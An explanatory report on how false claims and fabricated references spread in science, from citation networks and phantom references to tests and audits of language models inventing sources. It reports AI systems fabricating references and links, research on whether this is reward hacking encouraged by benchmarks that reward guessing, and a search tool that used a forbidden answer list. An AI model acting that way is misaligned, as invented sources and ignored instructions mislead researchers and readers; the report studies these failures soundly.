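Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg traced chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Of the roughly 220,000 chains supporting the claim, 95% passed through four reviews by the same research group. The total is so large because chains multiply quickly. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites ten others, those 20 citations make 100 two-step chains. The number of individual citations is a better guide to how one-sided the literature was. By 2007, 636 citations supported the claim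 and 21 were critical of it.

The claim also grew stronger as authors repeated it. One early paper suggested that the β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but dropped the hedge, stating that the deposits come before the other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that made some version of this statement, with 37 citations to back it up. Nine of those citations were to papers that did not address the order of events.

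Three papers also cited a study as confirming the claim, although the study had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of its five patients. Other authors then cited those three papers, or cited papers that cited them. A checker would catch the three quotation errors by reading the study. But the later authors may have accurately reported what their own sources said, so checking their citations against those sources might reveal nothing wrong.

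Greenberg ran a simulation in which every paper that supported the claim also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities, by a measure similar to those search engines use for web pages. He also obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight of them contained the same kinds of distortion. Some proposals used these distortions directly to justify the research.

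Greenberg chose a single claim to trace, so his study can't show how often such things happen, and he did not test whether the claim was true. Deciding what a sentence claims also takes judgement, though a second neurologist checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in an analysis of 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

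### One trial out of four

It is hard to tell from a citation network whether authors ignored contrary evidence or never saw it. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, examined a much smaller literature, in which authors had little excuse for not knowing the contrary evidence. In the 1960s, four randomised trials tested whether people who already had heart disease benefited from changing the fats in their diet. The Oslo trial's author thought the results supported the diet, but the researchers who ran the other three thought theirs did not. All four trials were in print by 1968, and no comparable trial with full results appeared before an influential US conference on cholesterol in 1984.

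Leng found 62 reviews from those years that discussed at least one of the trials. Of the 28 that favoured the diet, 23 cited only the Oslo trial and one cited all four. Of the 17 neutral reviews, six cited all four. In total, the Oslo trial received 57 citations and the other three received 64 between them, so the literature looks balanced until the reviews are sorted by their conclusions.

Copying could explain this, if reviewers who favoured the diet took their references from earlier reviews that had already left out the other trials. But they could also have made up their minds first and picked the trial that suited them. Leng discusses both possibilities and can't decide between them, because a correctly copied reference looks the same as one the reviewer chose.

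To support the copying explanation, Leng cites Simkin and Roychowdhury as having found that authors read only 20% of the literature they cite. The two made that claim in 2002, based on famous physics papers, and had toned it down by the time Leng cited it. Mindwise repeats the 20% figure.

### Numbers with nothing behind them

Sometimes the chain of citations ends at a source that contains the claim but no evidence for it. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traces the widespread claim that lichens dominate 8% of the Earth's land, which nobody has measured. Larson had helped to spread the figure, and this enabled him to trace it.

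In 1974, as a graduate student, Larson heard the lichen expert Vernon Ahmadjian mention 8% in a seminar, without a source. Larson used the number in a conference talk in 1986 and in the published summary a year later, without crediting Ahmadjian. In a 1995 letter to the journal *BioScience*, Ahmadjian attributed the figure to Larson, apparently not realising that it had started with him. Since then authors have cited one or the other as the source.

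Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 academic papers. Seventeen had changed the number to values between 6% and 10%, and at least 18 had replaced "dominated" with something else, such as cover or diversity. At least 12 presented the figure as a certainty instead of an estimate. But many papers repeated Larson or Ahmadjian accurately. A checker who compared those papers with the works they cited would find no error, since both sources give the figure.

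Ole Bjørn Rekdal found something similar in 2014 when he investigated the story about iron in spinach. He was prompted by a sentence in a 1995 medical article by Larsson, which Lusk quotes in *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* The sentence blamed spinach's reputation on a misplaced decimal point that had made its iron content look ten times too high, and cited a 1981 article by Hamblin. Rekdal looked up Hamblin's article. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *This is the new myth*, Hamblin dated the mistake to the 1890s and its discovery to the 1930s, whereas Larsson had written of a myth from the 1930s. Hamblin gave no references for any of this.

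Hamblin and Larsson were both trying to correct bad science, but the decimal point story was itself unsupported. Mike Sutton had argued in 2010 that the exaggerated iron figures had another cause, such as contaminated samples or a mix-up between fresh and dried spinach. *The wrong old narrative*, a later investigation, found a real decimal error in a 1939 article in *Science*, but it concerned dried peas and beans. The investigation suggests that the nutritionist Arnold Bender may have remembered it as spinach and so started the story in the 1970s. That is possible, but it relies on a guess about what Bender was thinking.

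Corrections don't necessarily stop errors like these from spreading. Harzing (2025), in *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices*, traces the belief that most academic papers are never cited, with estimates as high as 90%, to a few weak sources, including news items in *Science* and a journalist's report of a presentation. Later studies found that uncited papers were far less common, but academics kept citing the old sources and largely ignored the new ones.

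### The phantom reference

In all these cases the cited works exist, unlike "The art of writing a scientific article", a phantom reference that the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format theirs. The full entry lists Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* for 2000. Kroonenberg came across the reference and looked for the article because he had a former colleague called Van de Geer.

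That explained where the entry came from, but not why almost 400 papers cited it. Harzing and Kroonenberg noticed that nearly 90% of the citing papers were in conference proceedings, mostly in an Elsevier series called *Procedia*. The phantom reference was often the first or last entry in the list. Harzing then came across it in the reference list of a template that one conference gave its authors, a sample paper to overwrite with their own text. Some authors had apparently kept the entry as a model while they typed their own references, then forgotten to delete it. A few had also left in the template's sample references to a book and a book chapter.

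This required very little carelessness. *Procedia* had published nearly 85,000 papers, and the phantom reference appeared in fewer than 0.5% of them. Retraction Watch contacted several of the authors, who all attributed the citation to some kind of mistake.

The case also complicates the argument that identical misprints show authors copying from one another. The false entry appears hundreds of times, but most authors who used it probably got it separately from the same template, without seeing it in another paper. A database can likewise put the same wrong page number into many records. Identical errors show a common source, but finding out whether that source was an earlier paper takes detective work like Harzing's.

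Leftover template text doesn't fully explain the later citations. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found that the count had passed 500, two years after newspapers in several countries had covered the story. Nineteen journal articles from 2018 and 2019 listed the phantom reference, and Harzing could read 11 of them in full. Three of those listed it without mentioning it in the text. The other eight, in fields as far apart as corrosion and pattern recognition, cited it to support specific statements, none of which were about writing articles.

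Harzing suspects that numbered references contributed to the error, perhaps along with a bug in the typesetting software. In six of the eight articles, the phantom was reference 1. If an author leaves a stray entry at the top of a numbered list, a "[1]" in the text that was meant for a real paper points to the phantom. The text shows only a number, so nobody would notice without checking the reference list.

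## Controlled tests: how often language models fabricate references

The phantom reference spread because authors left someone else's false entry in their lists, but a language model can write a new false reference whenever a user asks for sources. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking models for references and trying to find each one. Models without a search tool fabricate between 8% and 98% of their references, depending on the model and the request.

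### Why models make up references

In pretraining, the first of two stages in training a language model, a program repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whatever comes next in a huge collection of text. This teaches the model the form of a reference far better than the details of any obscure paper, and those details can't be worked out from the form. A paper's topic, such as sleep in nurses, narrows down the journal, but not the third author or the last digits of the DOI.

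The errors in model-written references fit this explanation. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 answers that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the models had typically named the right first author and invented the others. This may be because papers often refer to earlier work by the first author and year alone, so those details appear more often in the training text.

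*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument that pretraining leads to errors like these even if everything in the training text is true. It uses birthdays as an example because one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing then estimates that about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. The model still gives a date, because the text it imitates usually does, and with 365 dates to choose from it is almost always wrong.

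Their theorem puts a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- N is the number of training examples.
- s is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by N.
- E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday (if it varies between questions, the smallest number counts).
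- δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. Pretraining tends to make this small.

With s = 0.20 and 100 million training examples, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is close to zero.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of this work, opens with the example of invented article titles, but the theorem applies less well to references than to birthdays. A published paper's title usually appears several times, on the publisher's page, in indexes and in later reference lists, and the theorem doesn't require a model to get such facts wrong. A request for a source may also have many acceptable answers. The theorem therefore explains well why models make things up about subjects with little documentation, but it can't predict what share of references they will fabricate.

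It also covers only the first stage of training. In the second, called post-training, developers adjust the model to give useful answers, and they could teach it to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of models discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They suggest stating in each question how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses nine, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 90%.

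It is harder to show that rewards of this kind cause fabricated references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve versions of openly available models, some from before post-training and others from its successive stages. Each answered 900 questions about sources in law, science and medicine. With no further instruction, about 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one citation that was fabricated or didn't support the claim. Asking for at least two citations raised this to 74%. The request didn't have this effect on the versions from before post-training, though they rarely cited anything. Length explains only part of the rise, because asking for a long answer without mentioning citations led to a rate 28 points lower than asking for citations did (13 points lower under the preregistered analysis plan).

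Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate references because training rewarded it, post-training would raise the fabrication rate most for real but obscure works. However, the rate rose about as steeply for well-known works. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, since a model that was only following an instruction to cite could produce the same results.

### Tests without a search tool

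The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, though both models are now long out of date.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o in June 2025 (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They asked it for six reviews on mental health and gave it no documents to work from. Before calling a reference fabricated, they searched several databases and checked the relevant journal issue. Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. Of the 33 fabricated references with a DOI, 21 had one that led to an unrelated article.

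The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The mechanism predicts this pattern, because depression has a larger literature and training data contain more about it. Narrower questions had a less consistent effect. Asking about digital treatments instead of asking for a general overview raised the rate from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but lowered it from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. Each of these figures comes from a single review, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

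Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three newer models on 10 March 2026. They turned search off, told each model not to invent anything, and asked it for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Two specialists, who didn't know which model had written which references, checked all 300 and found that 28.3% were fabricated. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. In total, 55% of the references contained an error, including smaller mistakes. A missing identifier was a weak sign of fabrication, since 54% of the fabricated references lacked one, as did 26% of the others.

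Fabricated references also tended to come in batches. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on dangerously high pressure inside the skull, but nine of ten on a complication of bleeding around the brain. Because of this clustering, the test is less informative than 100 independent references per model would be, and the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 could be due to chance. GPT-5.3's rate is higher than GPT-4o's in the earlier test, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because the subjects differed and Seifi and Seyfi asked only for recent papers.

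Topaz and colleagues ran a much larger test in April and July 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% gave a title that matched nothing in four indexes. Rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across the models, which included both leading models and very small ones that few researchers would choose. The five models released in 2026, which better represent current systems, fabricated references in 35.3% of their answers and got every checked detail right in 31.8%. The newest of these came out in May, so the figures don't cover the strongest models now available.

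The passages may also have been unusually difficult. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was one that Topaz and colleagues had identified as fabricated. Some of those passages may make claims that no real paper supports, which would raise the fabrication rate. The models rarely reproduced the published false reference and usually invented a different one.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a low rate, 13.0%, but very rarely declined. A user who needs a reference would get a real one from Sonnet far more often, though when Opus declines, the user at least knows it has no reliable reference to give.

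Tests in other fields show a similarly wide range. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, had 13 models write 375,440 references across 40 areas of computer science and found fabrication rates from 14% to 95%. They compared only titles, so a real paper with a badly garbled title counts as fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though its count includes many references that narrowly missed a match and are probably real. Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. A model's size is a more consistent guide than its age. For every developer whose models Topaz and colleagues tested in more than one size, the smallest model produced the fewest references they could verify.

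| Test | Models | References or answers | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 636 | 55% and 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 176 | 19.9% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 | 300 | 8%, 27% and 50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | 24,518 | 55.4% (35.3% for the five from 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models | 375,440 | 14% to 95%, judged by title alone |
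| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | 10 models | 69,557 | 11% to 57%, including near matches |

### The wording of the request

Models mostly fabricate references when users ask for sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also put its questions to the ten models without requesting sources, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. The fabrication rate was 19 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work, and it was higher for all ten models. This may be because older, famous papers have had more time to appear in other papers' reference lists, while the newest may have come out after the model's training.

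*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compared 36 documents from four systems and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. Without such requirements, the systems more often made claims with no support, which is not much better. Letting the model abstain seems more promising than requiring more citations. When Naboulsi wrote in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

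Comparing references from several models can also help identify fabrications. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 95.6% of the references that at least three models gave were real. Well-known papers appear in every model's training text, whereas each model tends to invent different titles. However, this check favours famous papers and may discard a real but obscure one.

### Tests with a search tool

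Many chatbots can now search before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them, so it doesn't have to produce references from memory. It can still make mistakes if it generates a title or link instead of copying it from the search result.

In April 2025, Kang, Yuan and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions from parents about hypospadias, a condition in which a boy's urethra opens in the wrong place (*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, 2026). All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that draws on published literature, were real. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references (33%), and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33 (15%).

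DeepSeek's 33% fabrication rate is misleadingly low because 20 of its 39 references only mentioned guidelines in general terms. Of the 19 that named a specific work, 13 were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 references were equally vague. Getting 47 real references out of 47 is impressive, but a system that fabricated 6% of its references would get the same result about one time in 20.

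The five chatbots also differed in many ways besides search, so the comparison can't show how much of OpenEvidence's advantage came from search. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, found a similar contrast in tests that librarians ran in August and September 2024. OpenEvidence invented no references, while ChatGPT invented about 70% of its references. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, invented 3%.

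OpenEvidence cited real references but still gave unsafe advice. Doctors who reviewed the hypospadias answers raised nine warnings of the most serious kind, five of them about OpenEvidence. One of its errors was to recommend routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition.

The most recent test of searching tools found no fabricated articles. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five tools to find papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the searches took place in July and August 2026. Together the five reports named 57 different articles a total of 120 times. Two of the reports gave some articles the wrong title.

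The tools' main failing was that they missed papers. The best found only 42 of the 102 articles that a human search had found. The prompt required evidence that each article contained the phrase, which probably helped prevent fabrications. The test also covered only one narrow subject. Al Kalbani and colleagues excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the answer list despite an instruction not to. Even with the list, NotebookLM reported one article that doesn't exist, with a DOI belonging to an unrelated paper.

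### Invented links

Systems that search the web often cite pages by their addresses, which a model can also invent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links in answers from ten commercial systems. It counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented, depending on the system.

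Two of the ten systems were "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and then write a long report. Together, they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that did a simpler search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems, so the results don't show that longer research generally leads to more invented links.

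Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower limits, which seems too confident because the archive is incomplete. A real page that disappeared before anyone saved it would count as invented. The rates also can't be compared directly with the share of fabricated references, because a reference to a real paper can include an invented link, and a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

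Broken links are easy to detect automatically. In a further experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of links the tool found to be broken fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20%, but most of those sampled were live pages that block automated visitors or restrict access. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the same tool because it kept proposing links the tool had already rejected.

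### Why published papers have much lower rates

A model that fabricates 35% of its references in a test will not cause 35% of the references in AI-assisted papers to be fabricated. The share in published papers depends on three quantities multiplied together:

a × f × u

Here a is the share of published papers' references that authors got from a model, f is the share of those that are fabricated, and u is the share of fabricated references that nobody catches before publication. The calculation ignores the small effect of removing the references that people do catch. For example, if authors get 2% of their references from models, 35% of those are fabricated and people catch nine in ten of the fabricated ones, the published rate is 0.02 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.07%, or about one reference in 1,400. The 2% and the nine in ten are only illustrations. Controlled tests measure f, and only for the models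 and requests they use.

For many authors, *a* is close to zero because they use a model only to polish, translate or format text that already has its references. A model can still change entries while formatting them, but none of these tests measured how often that happens. Authors who ask for references may use a tool that searches, which lowers *f*.

The value of u depends on how carefully people check. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting reference records into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Some of those records surely came from reliable databases, but the answers suggest that a fabricated reference often gets through once it is in a draft.

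Even so, most use of language models doesn't seem to put fabricated references into print. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Yet *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that their audit found a fabricated reference in only about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026. Even if the audit missed nine in ten affected papers, the true share would be under 4%.

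## Audits of published papers: how many fabricated references got in

In 2026 several teams searched large collections of published papers for fabricated references. Every team that compared years found a rise, most of it since mid-2024. For 2025, estimates of the share of papers with at least one fabricated or untraceable reference range from about 0.2% in biomedicine to 6% at some computer science conferences.

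Most of the teams used a program to flag suspicious references and then tried to find out whether the cited works existed. The largest audit instead measured how much the share of unmatched references had grown since ChatGPT came out, without deciding which of them were fabricated.

### The rise in unmatched references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a study led from Cornell University, covers 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The rest were a random 10% sample of open-access articles in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of full-text biomedical papers. The researchers removed preprints from that sample, so it represents peer-reviewed journals.

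The team's program checks only titles, and it skips the 18.2% of references that don't give one. As the supplement to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes, the others go through three steps:

1. The program searches the combined records of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another free catalogue of papers, and retrieves the 20 most similar titles. It accepts a match if the titles differ by no more than three characters, or if the differences come to at most 10% of their combined length. It also accepts a match if the longer title begins or ends with the whole of the shorter one, provided the shorter has at least ten letters or digits. This step matches 95.1% of references.
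2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, discards references to news articles, software manuals and other non-academic sources, which leaves 2.33% unmatched. It then extracts the titles again, in case the first attempt picked up a journal's name by mistake, and the program repeats the search. This leaves 1.54%.
3. The program looks for the remaining references in Google Scholar. It accepts a reference if Google Scholar has the paper itself, a citation-only entry with at least three citations, or at least three records containing the exact title.

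These rules err toward accepting references as real. An invented title such as "Read before you cite! Evidence from chemistry" would pass the first step, because it begins with the full title of Simkin and Roychowdhury's paper. Elsevier's phantom reference, which has hundreds of citations, would probably pass the third step.

A title check also misses references that attach false authors to a real title. The Cornell team considers such cases relatively minor, citing Tramèr's analysis of arXiv, but they may be more common than the team suggests. Of the 30 fabricated references that *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed in computing education papers, 17 had a real title, though that audit specifically checked for wrong authors.

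The references left at the end still include real works, such as articles in obscure journals. To allow for them, the Cornell team estimated the excess unmatched rate, which is how far the unmatched share has risen above its level before language models. They fitted this equation to the individual references:

U = α + ε + γ + random error

- U is 1 if the reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched.
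- α is the starting level.
- ε is the change in a given month compared with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This is the excess unmatched rate.
- γ adjusts for the journal or other venue named in the reference. Without it, a shift towards citing poorly indexed journals would look like fabrication.

By August 2025, the excess had reached these levels:

| Collection | Excess unmatched rate | About one reference in | Estimated number that month |
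|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 260 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 480 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

The team's most quoted figure, 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections, is less exact than it looks. The data stop in August, so the team projected the rest of the year by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly numbers. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, and its number is scaled up from the 10% sample. That sample has about 280,000 references a month, so a fabrication rate of 0.27% amounts to only about 760 fabricated references.

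SSRN has by far the highest rate (1.91%) but a small count (767). Dividing the count by the rate gives only about 40,000 references for August, whereas the SSRN data average nearly 400,000 a month before exclusions. That month's rate is therefore based on a small part of the data.

An increase in unmatched references could also have innocent causes. Papers from 2025 cite other papers from 2025, for example, and some of those may not have reached the indexes when the team searched. The best evidence against this explanation is a check by hand. The team first calculated what share of the unmatched references should be fabricated, using

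p = ε / (ε + u)

where u is the unmatched share before ChatGPT. If u were 0.3%, for instance, an excess of 0.39% would mean that about 57% of unmatched references were fabricated. Eight students then searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the calculated share was within the margin of error of what the students found.

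With only 100 references per collection, that margin is about ten percentage points either way. The check could therefore have missed a moderate error in the estimates, but it would have shown if the rise consisted mostly of real papers. The rise also appeared each time the team tried looser rules, which accept more references as real.

### Confirmed cases in biomedicine

The figure of one paper in 277 comes from *Fabricated citations*, an audit in which Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) tried to identify individual fabricated references. They examined nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They could check 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references, because the other 23% had no PMID.

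When a PMID led to a paper that didn't match the reference, the reference went through several filters. Simple rules removed mismatches caused by the program misreading the entry. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then removed references whose titles looked like loose versions of real ones. For example, one reference listed a paper as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", but the real title is much longer and spells out "intellectual disabilities". Finally, the program removed any reference whose work it could find in one of four databases.

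This left 4,046 references in 2,810 papers that the program classified as fabricated. Topaz and colleagues put the program's precision at 91%, based on a sample of 500 entries that three reviewers judged without seeing its results. That would mean roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 really are fabricated. They did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed, as Practical Neurology also points out.

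In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 rate. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose about 12-fold in two years, from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) applies the 12-fold figure to papers instead of references.

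These rates are far below the Cornell team's for the same archive. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues were finding roughly one fabricated reference per 7,700 checked, while the Cornell team's rate for August was one in 370. The difference is probably partly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PMID, and an invented paper has no PMID of its own.

### A sample from five large publishers

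*Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, the citation-checking company, looked at a much smaller sample that covered all subjects. Naddaf and Quill report that the company randomly selected more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including book chapters and conference papers, with equal numbers from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley.

The company's software gave each publication a risk score based on how many of its references had serious problems and how closely those problems resembled a language model's mistakes. The company had learned what such mistakes look like by generating 20,000 artificial papers with two models. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were real, and the journalists couldn't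 reach a conclusion about the remaining 13.

Sixty-five out of 4,000 is about 1.6%. The article's estimate of more than 110,000 publications with an invalid reference comes from applying that rate to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025. The estimate counts publications, so it isn't comparable with the Cornell team's count of 146,932 references.

Even if the sample represents all publishers, sampling error makes anything from about 85,000 to 140,000 plausible. The sample may not be representative, because the five publishers are large companies with more resources for checking references than small publishers have. The journalists also checked only the 100 most suspicious publications, although the software had flagged a few hundred more as somewhat risky. Both points suggest that the true number is higher. But the sample had no publications from before ChatGPT for comparison,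 so some of the 65 may contain mistakes that people made. Morley, the company's co-founder, says the problems differ from those his team saw before language models became common.

### Computer science conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences, and many use language models heavily. Several audits have focused on their conference papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at the three main computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP).

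The researchers' program extracted about 742,000 references, kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, and searched four databases for their titles. It couldn't find 4,104 of them, which came from 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked these papers by hand, stopping work on each paper once they had confirmed one fabricated reference. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such paper, or if the closest real paper differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors.

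They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The true numbers are probably higher, because the program ignored references to most journals and books. Hand-checking was essential because most of the references the program couldn't find were real. Only 5.5% of papers with a single unmatched reference had at least one fabricated reference, compared with 61% of papers with four unmatched references and all ten papers with nine or more.

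The same data allow a rough test of the Cornell team's method. The program failed to match 0.44% of references in 2024 and 0.63% in 2025. At the 2024 rate, about 1,960 references from 2025 would have gone unmatched, but the actual number was 2,804, an excess of roughly 840. The papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication together had at least 750 unmatched references, nearly all from 2025. Some of these may be real works, but 750 is close enough to 840 to suggest that fabrication explains most of the excess.

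Xu and colleagues, who ran the test of 13 models, also audited 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on AI and computer security. The program flagged 2,530 references, and a team of 16 spent about a month checking them. Only 739 were invalid, and they appeared in 604 papers (1.07% of those audited). The share of papers affected stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

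"Invalid" references here include real works with badly wrong details, so the rate of nearly 1% before ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that authors were already fabricating references regularly. The most common example, which appears in 16 papers, garbles the title of AugMix, a real paper on image recognition. The checkers traced the mistake to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title. The rise of about 0.7 percentage points in 2025 is therefore a better guide to the effect of language models than the full 1.61%.

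Audits of the same conference can also give very different results. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Its staff confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from that year has at least two fabricated references. They report a similar rate for USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

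Russinovich and colleagues also count references to real works if the author list is substantially wrong, which probably explains some of the difference. They don't count smaller discrepancies, such as a wrong year or a citation to a preprint that has since appeared in a journal. Their program checks several databases and then searches the web for anything it couldn't find. It flagged likely fabrications even in award-winning papers.

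Naddaf and Quill describe another audit, by Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, of four more computer science conferences in 2025. It found that 2–6% of papers had a reference with a reworded title or a reference that the researchers couldn't find in databases or journal archives. A reworded title can belong to a real paper, so this range probably overstates how many papers cite works that don't exist.

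In computing education the numbers are much smaller. The 30 fabricated references that *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed came from 14 papers, and one paper had seven of them. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but the number of papers containing them rose only from three to seven (2.3% of papers in 2026). If the true rate of affected papers had been the same in both years, a split at least as uneven as three to seven would happen about a third of the time, so this conference alone is weak evidence of a rise.

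The table brings these results together. Except in the first row, the rates are shares of papers or other publications, not of references.

| Audit | What it covered | What it counted | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central | References, as an excess unmatched rate | August 2025 | 0.39%, 0.21%, 1.91% and 0.27% |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central | Papers with a fabricated reference | 2023, 2025 and early 2026 | 0.04%, 0.22% and 0.36% |
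| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | Publications with a reference to a work that doesn't seem to exist | 2025 | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three computational linguistics conferences | Papers with a fabricated reference | 2024 and 2025 | 0.28% and 2.59% |
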